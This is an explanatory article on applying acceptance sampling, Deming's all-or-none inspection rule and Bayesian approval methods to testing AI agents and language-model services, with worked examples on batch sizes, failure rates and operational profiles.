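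If each update started a fresh record, a team could escape tightened inspection by making any small change. Carrying the old record over prevents this, but it may credit a new version with work that a different configuration did. A cautious compromise is to start every new configuration under tightened inspection, as the military standard does after a complete stop. An agent with a 3% failure rate would then reach a stop after seven batches on average instead of eleven. An agent at the AQL would have 13% of its batches rejected until it qualified for normal inspection.

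The rules also work partly through incentives. ISO says the scheme is meant to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer to keep the process average at least as good as the AQL. Returning a rejected lot puts that pressure on a factory, but an agent doesn't respond to it, so the pressure has to fall on the people who maintain the agent. Under Pan's proposal, a person reviews everything left in a rejected batch. If that person works for the company using the agent, and an outside vendor maintains it, the company pays for the vendor's failure. A contract could charge the review to the vendor. Within one company, the agent's maintainers could do the review themselves, since ISO allows the producer and the consumer to be two departments of the same firm.

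Amazon Web Services describes a related design that changes what an agent may do instead of how closely people inspect it. Each agent has a score out of 100. Between 41 and 70, it can write data but needs a person's approval for high-risk actions. Above 90, it has full access with only an audit afterwards. It moves up only if its score stays above the threshold throughout an observation window, and it moves down at once if its safety score falls below a floor. The military rules tighten inspection more slowly, after two rejected lots, because a single rejection is often bad luck. Waiting for a second rejection may be too risky with an agent that can do serious damage in a week.

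### One workflow, one configuration, one period

The Department of Defense requires each lot, as far as practical, to consist of items of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. A lot of agent work should therefore come from one workflow, one agent configuration and one period. Pan also argues for keeping workflows separate, because each has its own failure rate.

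Suppose a company pools a week's output from two workflows: 3,000 ticket summaries, of which 12 are wrong, and 200 refund decisions, of which 20 are wrong. The batch of 3,200 has 32 failures, or 1%, and would pass the 125-item plan nearly 97% of the time, even though one refund decision in ten is wrong. If the company had inspected the refunds separately, the table would have given a sample of 50 with one failure allowed, and the refunds would have passed only 2% of the time.

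The standard permits sampling each part of a lot in proportion to its size, but this does not fix the problem. A proportional sample would contain eight refund decisions, and there is a 42% chance that all eight would be correct. Even if one were wrong, the plan would count it toward the same limit of three as a badly worded summary.

Inspection can miss a change in the middle of the week in the same way. If a model update doubles or triples the failure rate on Wednesday night, the batch's failure rate is the average of the two. For example, if 1,600 updates with a 1% failure rate are followed by 1,600 with a 3% rate, the combined batch has a 2% failure rate and a 76% chance of passing inspection. The second half alone would have a 48% chance. Splitting the lot at the change would double the amount of inspection, because the table gives a sample of 125 for a lot of 1,600 as well as for one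 of 3,200. The company would also have to know about the change, and a vendor may alter the model behind a service without telling its customers.

Dividing the work into narrower lots makes each lot more uniform but requires more inspections. If the 3,200 items came from sixteen workflows with 200 items each, sixteen separate samples of 50 would take 800 inspections a week instead of 125. The company could let each workflow's output build up for longer, but the agent or its tasks would then have more time to change within a lot. A factory avoids this problem by making thousands of nearly identical parts in a day. Among agent tasks, dependency updates may come close to that. If an agent handles a little of everything, its owner can't divide the work into lots that are both large and uniform.

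### Rejecting work that has already taken effect

The Department of Defense requires the contractor to keep each lot intact in suitable storage, so a rejected lot can be held while someone decides what to do with it. A team can do the same with pull requests by leaving them unmerged until someone has inspected the sample. If the batch is rejected, Pan says a person should read every remaining pull request in it. Pan would also audit what the same workflow has recently merged, because the sample is evidence about the process as well as the items in it.

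Holding work for a week causes problems of its own, especially when an update closes a security hole, so a team may prefer to merge each change as soon as it passes the automated checks and inspect afterwards. By the time the team rejects the batch, other people may have built on the changes, and reversing them can break newer code. Even less can be reversed when an agent sends emails or pays refunds. At a 3% failure rate, a reviewer who finds four failures in a batch of 3,200 still has about 92 more in circulation and does not know where they are. The company can search for them, correct what it can and suspend the agent. Rejecting the batch is then a decision about the agent's future work, and it does not protect the affected customers unless the search finds their cases.

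The delay would be shorter under a provision of the military standard that lets inspectors draw the sample while the lot is still filling up, as long as they fix the lot's size beforehand. If they reach the rejection number early, they reject everything completed so far, and a new lot can begin only after someone has found and corrected the cause. With an agent that fails a tenth of its updates, the fourth failure comes after 40 inspections on average, when about 1,000 of the 3,200 updates are done, so the other 2,200 would never go out. This helps least with moderate faults, since at a 3% failure rate the sample often ends before the fourth failure appears.

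### An earlier transfer: checking annotated data

Researchers had applied acceptance sampling to machine learning before agents were common. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the labels that people attach to text or images to train models. Annotation projects often work in batches, and experts check a sample of each batch, usually without justifying the sample size. Klie and colleagues believed they were the first to study acceptance sampling for this purpose.

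They compared it with the more familiar approach of estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. In their stricter setting, a 1% error rate was acceptable and 3% was unacceptable, with a 1% producer's risk and a 10% consumer's risk. For a batch of 1,000 labels, a single-sample plan requires 428 inspections and allows eight errors. A double plan inspects 298 labels first, accepts the batch if there are at most four errors, rejects it if there are more than eleven, and otherwise inspects another 298. A sequential plan checks one label at a time and stops as soon as the running count of errors crosses an upper or lower boundary. Some plans were also curtailed, meaning that a further rule ends inspection early. Curtailed sequential plans stop at the size of the single sample.

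Klie and colleagues calculated that confidence intervals needed about twice as many inspections as the best sampling plan, a curtailed sequential one. They then ran each plan 1,000 times on two public datasets whose errors other researchers had already found. CoNLL 2003, which marks names in news text, had errors in 6.4% of the 3,380 sentences. IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, had errors in 2.0% of the 24,799 reviews. The relaxed setting used error rates of 2% and 5%, with looser risk limits.

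| Dataset and setting | Single sample | Curtailed sequential, on average | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 585 | 92 | 803 to 1,389 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 278 | 98 | 288 to 443 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 462 | 992 to 1,993 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260 to 501 |

The range for the confidence interval depends on the error rate the user assumes when planning the sample. Sequential inspection saved the most on CoNLL 2003, where the error rate was so far over the limit that about 90 sentences were enough to reject the dataset. On IMDB under the strict setting, the true error rate lay between the acceptable and unacceptable levels, and the verdicts were inconclusive. The last row shows that the single sample was not always smaller than the sample needed for an interval. An interval also estimates the error rate, which a sampling plan does not, so part of the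 plan's saving comes from providing less information.

Klie and colleagues did not try the method on a live annotation project but said someone should, and they released a software package that computes the plans. Two years later, Pan still thought almost nobody in AI engineering had adopted acceptance sampling. Labels are also an easier case than agent work, because a project can relabel a rejected batch before anyone trains a model on it, and written guidelines usually define the right label.

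Their advice on what to count as one item applies to agent work too. They sampled whole sentences, and called a sentence wrong if any name in it was wrong, because names in the same sentence tend to be right or wrong together. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026), four reviewers checked the details that two language models extracted from 30 vehicle recall notices. Of the 720 ratings, 98.6% were fully correct, which leaves about ten that were not. Those ten could all concern one notice or ten different ones, so the failure rate is 1.4% if the item is a single rating, but anywhere from 3% to 33% if it is a notice. With an AQL of 4%, the work would be well within the limit when counted by rating, but could be several times over it when counted by notice.

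## Deming's objection to sampling from a stable process

When a sample from a week's agent work contains too many failures, Pan advises having a person read the rest of the batch. That makes sense if a bad sample is a sign of a bad batch, but if the agent always fails at the same rate, the unread part of a rejected batch is on average no worse than the unread part of an accepted one. The statistician Alexander Mood published this result in 1943. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his teaching on quality control, later argued that a company buying from a stable process should usually inspect either everything or nothing.

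### Mood's theorem

Suppose a batch holds *N* tasks, each task fails independently with probability *p*, and a reviewer reads *n* of them. Let *r* be the number of failures in the sample and *s* the number in the rest. The two groups have no task in common, so the probability of getting both numbers is the product of two binomial probabilities:

$$P(r,s)=\binom{n}{r}p^r(1-p)^{n-r}\times\binom{N-n}{s}p^s(1-p)^{N-n-s}$$

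The second factor doesn't contain *r*, so the reviewer's findings don't change the odds for the unread tasks. In the batch of 3,200 dependency updates, with a sample of 125 and a steady failure rate of 1%, the other 3,075 updates contain about 31 failures on average, whether the sample has no failures or ten.

This is consistent with the hypergeometric formula, under which each failure the inspector draws leaves one fewer in the lot. The formula treats the lot's total number of failures as fixed, but the reviewer doesn't know that total, and a sample with many failures makes a high total more likely. When every item fails independently at the same rate, the two effects cancel exactly. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response*, gives this longer proof of the theorem, starting from the hypergeometric formula and averaging over all possible totals.

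Barnett was replying to a magazine article that used Mood's theorem to claim that a sample contains no information about its lot. The claim is wrong because the lot includes the sample. If the sample has *r* failures, the whole lot has *r* + (*N* − *n*)*p* on average, so each failure found raises the expected total by one. But sampling reduces the variance of the total by only the fraction *n*/*N*, which is 4% for 125 updates out of 3,200. If the reviewer then corrects the failures in the sample, any that remain are in the unread part, and the sample count doesn't help predict how many there are.

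Wheeler (2014), in *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1*, describes a plant that made 2,400 pieces a minute and judged each half-hour's output by inspecting six pieces. If any of the six was defective, the plant rejected all 72,000 pieces from that half-hour. Wheeler compared this to rolling dice. If the line steadily produced 1% defectives, the plant would reject about 6% of its half-hours, and the rejected pieces would be just as good as the accepted ones.

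An agent meets Mood's conditions if nobody changes its configuration, the mix of tasks stays the same, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. In such a week, reading the rest of an accepted batch would find just as many failures as reading the rest of a rejected one, so the company needs another basis for deciding how much to read.

### The all-or-none rule

Deming based that decision on cost. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains the rule he gave in *Out of the Crisis* for a company that builds purchased parts into a product. Inspecting one part costs *k*<sub>1</sub>, taking apart and repairing a product because a defective part got through costs *k*<sub>2</sub>, and finding a replacement part costs *k*. The rule assumes that the company is dealing with one kind of part, has replacements available, and tests the finished product in a way that always exposes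 a defective part.

With a share *p* of parts defective, inspecting every part costs *k*<sub>1</sub> + *kp* per part, and inspecting none costs *p*(*k*<sub>2</sub> + *k*). The replacement cost appears in both and cancels, which leaves a comparison between *k*<sub>1</sub> and *pk*<sub>2</sub>. The break-even failure rate is therefore

$$p^*=\frac{k_1}{k_2}$$

Below this rate, inspecting nothing is cheapest. Above it, inspecting everything is.

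In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each integrated circuit, when a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later. Testing would have broken even if 1% of the circuits were defective, but only 0.015% were. Testing them all wasted almost $0.30 per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate of 0.05%, so the store should have checked every one.

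Suppose a person can review one piece of an agent's work for $2 and an uncaught error costs $500. The break-even rate is 2/500, or 0.4%, which is one failure in 250 tasks. If the agent fails 0.2% of its tasks, unreviewed work costs $1 a task in errors, so a $2 review isn't worth it. At a 1% failure rate, unreviewed work costs $5 a task, so the company should review everything.

Reviewing a random tenth of the work at that rate costs $4.70 a task, of which $0.20 is for the reviews and $4.50 is for errors in the unreviewed work. Each extra review costs $2 and saves $5 on average, so if one review is worth doing, all of them are. A sampling plan has the same weakness. The table gives the average cost of a batch of 3,200 tasks under three policies, assuming that a reviewer catches every failure and reads all of any batch the plan rejects.

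| True failure rate | Review nothing | Sample 125, allow three failures | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $3,200 | $3,325 | $6,400 |
| 1% | $16,000 | $15,280 | $6,400 |
| 5% | $80,000 | $15,150 | $6,400 |

The sampling plan is never the cheapest of the three. At a 1% failure rate it is hardly better than no review, because it accepts 96% of the batches. If a company with these costs set its AQL at 1%, it would be treating a failure rate two and a half times its break-even rate as satisfactory.

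The result depends on the estimate of *k*<sub>2</sub>, which is harder to make for an agent than for a television because no final test is sure to catch a wrong refund before it reaches a customer. In a cost analysis of sampling inspection, Sato allows the cost of a passed defect to include lost customer goodwill as well as repairs. If the average escaped error costs $100 instead of $500, the break-even rate rises from 0.4% to 2%, and the policy for an agent that fails 1% of its tasks switches from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing. Imperfect review matters less, since at $500 per error the break-even rate rises only from 0.4% to 0.5% if reviewers miss a fifth of the failures.

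Some manufacturers already work this way. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Michel Baudin's Blog, 2017) describes accepting shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspecting everything from new or untrusted ones. It also reports that some car-parts makers can deliver a million units in a row without a defective. At that level, a sample of 125 would almost never include a defective unit.

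### When nobody knows the failure rate

Deming's rule needs a value for *p*, which the buyer gets from a control chart. The chart records the share of defectives in successive samples and shows whether the process is stable. SPC for Excel warns that a company that inspects nothing to sort good items from bad must still inspect enough to know that the supplier's process is under control. Deming's scheme therefore still uses sampling to measure the process.

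To rule out a failure rate at or above the break-even rate of 0.4% with 95% confidence, a company needs 748 tasks in a row without a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% has a 22% chance of doing this, so a company with a good agent will often have to test many more tasks before it can justify reviewing nothing.

In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, Deming (1975) distinguishes enumerative studies from analytic ones. An enumerative study estimates how many units in an existing collection belong to some class, for example to set a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study provides a basis for acting on the process to improve future product. Counting the faulty updates in last week's batch is enumerative, while deciding whether to let the agent continue is analytic. Testing an agent before launch is also analytic, so Deming's objection to sorting lots by sample doesn't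 apply to such a test. The objection applies most directly to Pan's weekly batches, and only in weeks when the agent's failure rate is already known and hasn't changed.

Several statisticians replied to Deming on this point. Barlow and Zhang published a Bayesian analysis of the inspection procedures he had discussed, in which the failure rate is uncertain and inspection results change its estimate. For someone who doesn't know the rate, the results of separate tasks aren't independent in the sense that Mood's theorem requires. A failure in the sample is evidence of a higher rate, and so a reason to expect more failures in the remaining tasks.

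Vander Wiel and Vardeman showed that the all-or-none conclusion holds for a much wider class of inspection plans than Deming's, even when inspectors make independent mistakes. It requires that items be defective independently and with the same probability, and that the total cost be the sum of each item's separate cost. Without those conditions, the best policy may be to inspect only some of the items. A company whose agent produces 3,200 updates a week and whose reviewers can read 500 might be in that position, since reading more would mean hiring a sixth or seventh reviewer, which costs more than another $2.

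The other common reply is that the failure rate varies from lot to lot. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, distinguishes a stable process, whose lots have failure counts that follow the binomial distribution, from one whose failure rate differs between lots. When the rate differs, the counts follow a mixture of binomials, and a sample helps the inspector identify which kind of lot it came from. Hald explains the classic plans' risk limits as protection against outliers, occasional lots that are much worse than usual. The switching rules in the military tables are another response to this variation.

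### Good and bad versions of an agent

Agent versions are a likely source of such variation. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, trained software to land a simulated aircraft and saved a copy of one controller after every million steps of training. The copies from seven, eight, nine and ten million steps landed safely 94.1%, 87.2%, 88.9% and 95.7% of the time. A company that tested the seven-million-step copy and then deployed the eight-million-step copy, assuming that more training could only help, would have more than doubled its failure rate.

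Suppose that half of an agent's versions fail 0.5% of their tasks and half fail 5%, and that the company can't tell which kind it has without a test. Each version may be stable on its own. The plan that samples 125 tasks and allows three failures passes a good version 99.6% of the time and a bad one 12.4% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a version is bad after each possible test result.

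| Failures in 125 tasks | Chance that the version is bad | Expected failures in the next 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 5 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 6 |
| 2 | 25% | 16 |
| 3 | 78% | 40 |
| 4 | 97% | 49 |

If every version had the same known failure rate, all the entries in the last column would be equal, by Mood's theorem. Here the forecast varies almost tenfold depending on the test result.

The test result still may not change the decision. If a review costs $2 and an escaped error costs $500, the break-even failure rate is 0.4%, which is lower than the failure rate of even the good versions. The company should then review all the work of every version, and the test is a waste of money. If an escaped error costs $100, the break-even rate is 2%, or 20 failures in 1,000 tasks. The company should then let a version work unreviewed if it fails the test zero, one or two times, but not if it fails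 three times.

In that case the test is worth its cost. Without it, the company would review every task at $2 each, because the average failure rate of 2.75% is above break-even. If the company tests each version and reviews only the work of versions that fail three or more test tasks, the average cost of reviews and errors falls to $1.34 a task. Reviewing the 125 test tasks costs $250, which the company recovers after about 380 tasks. *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs* (1961), a report from the University of Copenhagen, develops plans of this type for lots from two processes, with the sample size and acceptance number set together to minimise the average cost.

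### The chance that an approved agent is bad

With half of the versions bad, the plan that allows three failures approves 99.6 good versions and 12.4 bad ones out of every hundred of each kind submitted. The share of bad versions among those approved is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.124}{0.5\times0.124+0.5\times0.996}\approx 11\%$$

This share is close to the consumer's risk of 12.4% only because good and bad versions are equally common. If one version in ten were bad, the share would fall to 1.4%, but the consumer's risk would stay the same.

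The 11% is an average across the approved versions. Nearly all of those that passed without a failure are good, while most of those that passed with three are bad. Allowing two failures instead of three would cut the share of bad versions among those approved to 4.7% and still pass 97.5% of the good ones.

Metrologists, who study measurement, also separate the two risks. In *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025) consider tests that use up the sample, so the buyer cares only about the items left over, much as an agent's owner cares about future tasks. They use "specific consumer's risk" to mean the chance, given the sample, that what remains is bad. For a lot of 90 items and a limiting quality of 2%, one plan in the international standard for isolated lots tests 50 items and allows no failures. A lot with two defective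 items would pass 19% of the time. But if the buyer initially considers every possible number of defectives in the lot equally likely, then after a clean sample there is a 44% chance that the other 40 items include at least one defective.

Jiang and Yang calculate this second kind of risk for their landing controllers. A landing counts as safe only if the craft's position, speed, angle and leg contact are all within set limits at touchdown. They require a true success rate of at least 95%, which means a failure rate *p* of at most 5%. Before the test, they treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *S* safe landings and *F* failures, the chance that the controller falls short of the requirement is

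$$\text{false-approval risk}=\frac{\int_{0.05}^{1}p^F(1-p)^S\,dp}{\int_{0}^{1}p^F(1-p)^S\,dp}$$

The numerator adds up how well the results fit each unacceptable failure rate, and the denominator does the same for all rates. Jiang and Yang approve a controller when this risk is 5% or less and reject it when the risk is 95% or more. If the risk is in between, they run more landings, up to 100. They make no decision before the thirtieth landing. A controller that never failed would need 58 landings for approval, and one that failed once would need 92.

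They applied the method to twelve saved controllers trained with two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. The number in each controller's name below is the amount of training in millions of steps.

| Controller | Observed success | False-approval risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-7M | 94.1% | 75.85% | Undecided |
| PPO-8M | 87.2% | 99.95% | Reject |
| PPO-9M | 88.9% | 99.54% | Reject |
| PPO-10M | 95.7% | 42.71% | Undecided |
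| SAC-2M | 99.0% | 3.55% | Approve |

The other seven controllers were rejected. A simple gate that approves any controller with an observed success rate above 95% would have approved PPO-10M, even though there is more than a 40% chance that PPO-10M's true success rate is below 95%. Tuan and Sanyal's pass-rate gate would also have approved it.

These percentages depend on what the tester believed before the test. If an agent fails three of 125 tasks and its tester starts with all failure rates equally likely, as Jiang and Yang do, there is a 12% chance that the true rate is above 5%. If the tester instead believes that half of all versions fail 0.5% of the time and half fail 5% of the time, there is a 78% chance that this version has the 5% rate. The second figure is higher because that tester has ruled out rates of 2% or 3%, which could also explain the result, and three failures are three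 and a half times as likely at a 5% rate as at a 0.5% rate.

A company could base its starting beliefs on its own test results for every version it has tried, including those it rejected. Dodge and Romig distrusted such records, and changing the model behind the agent could make them outdated. Calculating the consumer's risk requires no such records, which is its main advantage. Jiang and Yang have tried their method only in a simplified simulation and have not yet checked whether about 5% of the controllers approved at a stated 5% risk are bad.

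## Approving a billing-support agent for varied future requests

A support service has to handle many kinds of customer problem, unlike a controller that lands simulated aircraft, which does the same job every time. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out what a company would have to specify before approving such a service. In Zhao's example, a language model reads the company's policy documents and a restricted summary of a customer's account. It answers billing questions and can recommend that a person take over, but it can't change the account.

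The company accepts a version of the service only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. Serious failures include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details, and telling a customer that a problem is resolved when it isn't. In Zhao's illustration, testers estimate a failure rate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance. All these numbers are hypothetical and only show how the rule works. Zhao does not recommend 2.5% as a limit.

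Even a system that can only talk can give costly wrong advice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an Air Canada customer who bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the bereavement discount later. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

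A conversation in Zhao's example begins with a new dispute and ends when the service gives an answer, the service hands the dispute to a person, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches its length limit. The company has to decide how to score each ending. If handovers never count as failures, a service that hands over every dispute will pass the test without settling any. The company would therefore also need to set how many disputes the service must settle itself.

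### A confidence bound as a sampling plan

After *k* failures in *n* independent conversations, the upper bound *p*<sub>U</sub> is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The left side is the formula for the probability of acceptance, with *k* as the acceptance number. The bound is below 2.5% exactly when an agent with a 2.5% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing so few times. Zhao's rule is therefore a sampling plan with a limiting quality of 2.5% and a consumer's risk of at most 5%. For 1,000 conversations, the acceptance number is 16, because 16 failures give a bound of 2.42% and 17 give a bound of 2.54%.

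Zhao's rule leaves the producer's risk open. The table shows how often plans of different sizes would approve agents with three true failure rates.

| Conversations | Serious failures allowed | Approval at a 2.5% failure rate | At 1.8% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 0 | 4.9% | 12% | 30% |
| 500 | 6 | 3.3% | 20% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 3.6% | 37% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 38 | 4.5% | 67% | over 99.9% |

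In a 1,000-conversation test, an agent with a true failure rate of 1.8% meets the company's requirement but has only a 37% chance of approval. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 4,600 conversations. A developer facing the 1,000-conversation test should therefore aim for a failure rate near 1%.

Zhao's rule limits the consumer's risk, whereas Tuan and Sanyal's gate fixes the pass rate. Under Zhao's rule, the highest observed failure rate that can pass therefore rises with the sample size, from 1.2% for 500 conversations to 1.6% for 1,000 and 1.9% for 2,000.

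Zhao doesn't say how many conversations produced the illustrative 1.8% failure rate and 2.9% bound, but 12 failures in 667 independent conversations would give both figures. Conversations that share a customer or a billing error carry less information, so the company would need more of them. Zhao notes that a bound of 2.9% doesn't prove that the true rate is above the 2.5% limit. More evidence might support approval. At the same observed rate, 1,000 conversations would give a bound of 2.66%, which is still too high, but 1,500 would give 2.47%, which is low enough. But adding conversations until the bound drops below the limit carries the same risk as repeated submission, so the company has to fix the sample size beforehand or use a plan designed for several checks.

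### What takes the place of the lot

The company has no manufactured lot to sample, so it needs a population of future disputes from which to draw its test conversations. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, define the population for a software test as every possible scenario of use, each represented according to how often it occurs. They insist that it include infrequent and exceptional uses as well as common ones.

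An operational profile describes this population, and *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to determine one. Slides about the method (Musa, 1999) include part of the profile of a call-handling system, in which answered voice calls with no pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered voice calls with no pager make up 17%, and fax calls make up 15%. For the billing service, the profile would give the share of each kind of dispute. Zhao would also distinguish disputes by language, customer circumstances and the documents the service can retrieve.

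A conversation has several steps, and Poore and Trammell describe a way to sample whole sequences. The tester lists the states that a user can be in, gives each possible next step a probability, and generates test cases by following random paths. Suppose that 20% of customers dispute the service's first answer, and that 40% of those who dispute any answer also dispute the next one. Then 3.2% of conversations reach a third dispute, and a test of 1,000 conversations should include about 32 that do. In the model, the next step depends only on the current state. If a third dispute tends to go differently from a first, the tester has to treat them as separate states, so a realistic model can become large.

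The probabilities can come from records of past use or from interviews with users. Poore and Trammell say that one model may need several sets of probabilities for different groups of users, and that these may change as the system matures. Where nothing is known, they suggest making every next step equally likely. Although mathematically neutral, this can badly misrepresent a billing service. If contested bills make up 5% of requests and routine questions the rest, equal probabilities would raise contested bills to 50%, ten times their actual share.

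The tester also has to be able to recognise the categories in real requests. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read a chemical's official hazard statements from a web page, and divided the chemicals into those with one statement and those with several. As the paper acknowledges, this division requires knowing the correct answer, so a company couldn't use it to sort a log of incoming requests without a substitute such as molecular size. The category "contested" has the same problem if the company can recognise it only at the end of a conversation. The company could instead use something it knows at the start, such as whether the customer has complained about the same bill before.

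Even a correct list of disputes leaves out how customers will word them. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A test written in tidy sentences may therefore give misleading results for a service whose customers type in fragments or paste in part of a bill. Conversations drawn from real records already contain this variation, but anyone writing test conversations would have to reproduce it at realistic frequencies.

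Rabanser and colleagues object that agents have no fixed distribution of tasks over which to average a failure rate. An agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers didn't list, and its surroundings keep changing. This objection is hard to answer for a general-purpose assistant but has less force for a service that handles only one company's billing disputes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes limiting each claim about an agent to a stated operating domain, level of autonomy, set of actions and set of controls, with conditions under which the claim expires. These limits reduce the number of situations that the agent's reliability profile has to describe, though they don't establish how often each situation will occur.

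Zhao's argument covers language-model services and leaves a full framework for agents to future research. If the billing service could issue refunds, its profile would have to include the state of the payment system and current permissions. A correct final answer would no longer be enough to count as success, because the service might have issued the same refund twice along the way.

### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

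To find faults, a tester chooses conversations likely to cause trouble, such as a dispute over two overlapping charges on a closed account. To estimate the failure rate, the tester samples conversations at the frequencies expected in use and counts how many fail. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls the first approach debug testing and the second operational testing. Zhao calls the second acceptance testing. Debug testing alone gives no defensible estimate of reliability, because the share of tests that fail depends on which cases the tester chose.

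The number of faults is a poor guide too, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A team could therefore fix an agent's faults on many unusual billing cases and barely change what customers experience.

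Operational testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so it can be a good way to improve software as well as measure it. Frankl and colleagues compared it with debug testing by how reliable a program would be after developers had fixed every failure the tests revealed, and they constructed cases that favored each approach. Debug testing does better when testers guess correctly where the important faults are, but it can waste effort on faults that users will almost never meet. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper about autonomous vehicles, reports that some acceptance tests rely entirely on deliberately chosen cases. Tuan and Sanyal's simulation gate for agents also relies entirely on such cases.

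Public benchmarks for agents don't sample from expected use either. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) argues that a benchmark needs tasks difficult enough to separate stronger agents from weaker ones. It also recommends tasks that require structurally different sequences of tool use, instead of many near-duplicates. Both recommendations are sensible for ranking agents. But if 70% of customers ask why this month's bill went up, about 70% of a representative sample should be near-duplicates of that question.

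A hard benchmark can therefore make an agent look worse than it would be in service, and can also miss rare but expensive failures. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) describes a "representativeness gap" between benchmarks and real deployments, because benchmarks cover a narrower range of situations and include few of the rare ones. The size of both errors varies, so a company can't correct for them by adjusting the score by a fixed amount.

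Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured a related mismatch across 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations in the United States. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples, although 88% of its work is digital. Benchmark designers have therefore not been sampling from work in general, let alone from one company's billing disputes. The figures don't show how far the benchmarks differ from actual use, because employment doesn't measure what people ask agents to do.

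### When the mix of requests changes

Suppose the service fails 0.5% of routine requests and 12% of contested ones. If 5% of requests are contested, its overall failure rate is

$$0.95\times0.5\%+0.05\times12\%\approx1.1\%$$

The plan with 1,000 conversations and 16 failures allowed would approve the service 95% of the time. If a price rise then makes 20% of requests contested, the overall failure rate becomes 2.8%, and the same plan would approve the service less than 1% of the time, even though the agent hasn't changed and is no worse at either kind of request. The failure rate passes the 2.5% limit once contested requests exceed about 17% of the total.

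The mix of requests can also change because something else improves. If a new help page halves the number of routine requests, the contested share rises from 5% to 9.5% and the failure rate from 1.1% to 1.6%. But every 1,000 requests the service used to receive become 525, and failures fall from eleven to about eight. The company therefore needs to look at the number of failures as well as the rate before deciding whether the change matters.

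*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the mix can matter for real models. Four models took two reading tests, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which asks high-school-level multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The table weights these scores by three mixes from the paper.

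| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

A company whose work resembled the first mix would see little difference between the two models. With the third mix, GPT-4o would fail more than twice as often. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose these mixes for illustration rather than measuring them from users. GPT-4o's score on RACE-H is surprisingly low given that the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82.0%, and something about how the test was run may have lowered it. If GPT-4o's true score were higher, the mix would matter less, but it would still matter unless the model did equally well on both tests.

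A company that expects its mix to change can prepare for this when it designs the test. With 1,000 conversations drawn in proportion to current use, about 50 will be contested. The company could instead test 500 of each kind and correct for the difference afterwards. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of a request type in use, *Q*(*x*) its share in the test, and *F* equal 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The estimated failure rate is then

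$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}F_i$$

Suppose the test finds 60 failures among the 500 contested conversations and three among the 500 routine ones. The uncorrected failure rate is 6.3%, which is a poor estimate of the rate in current use. When 5% of requests are contested, each contested failure has a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and each routine failure has a weight of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The weighted estimate is (6 + 5.7)/1,000, or about 1.2%. If the contested share rises to 20%, the same results give an estimate of about 2.9% without another test.

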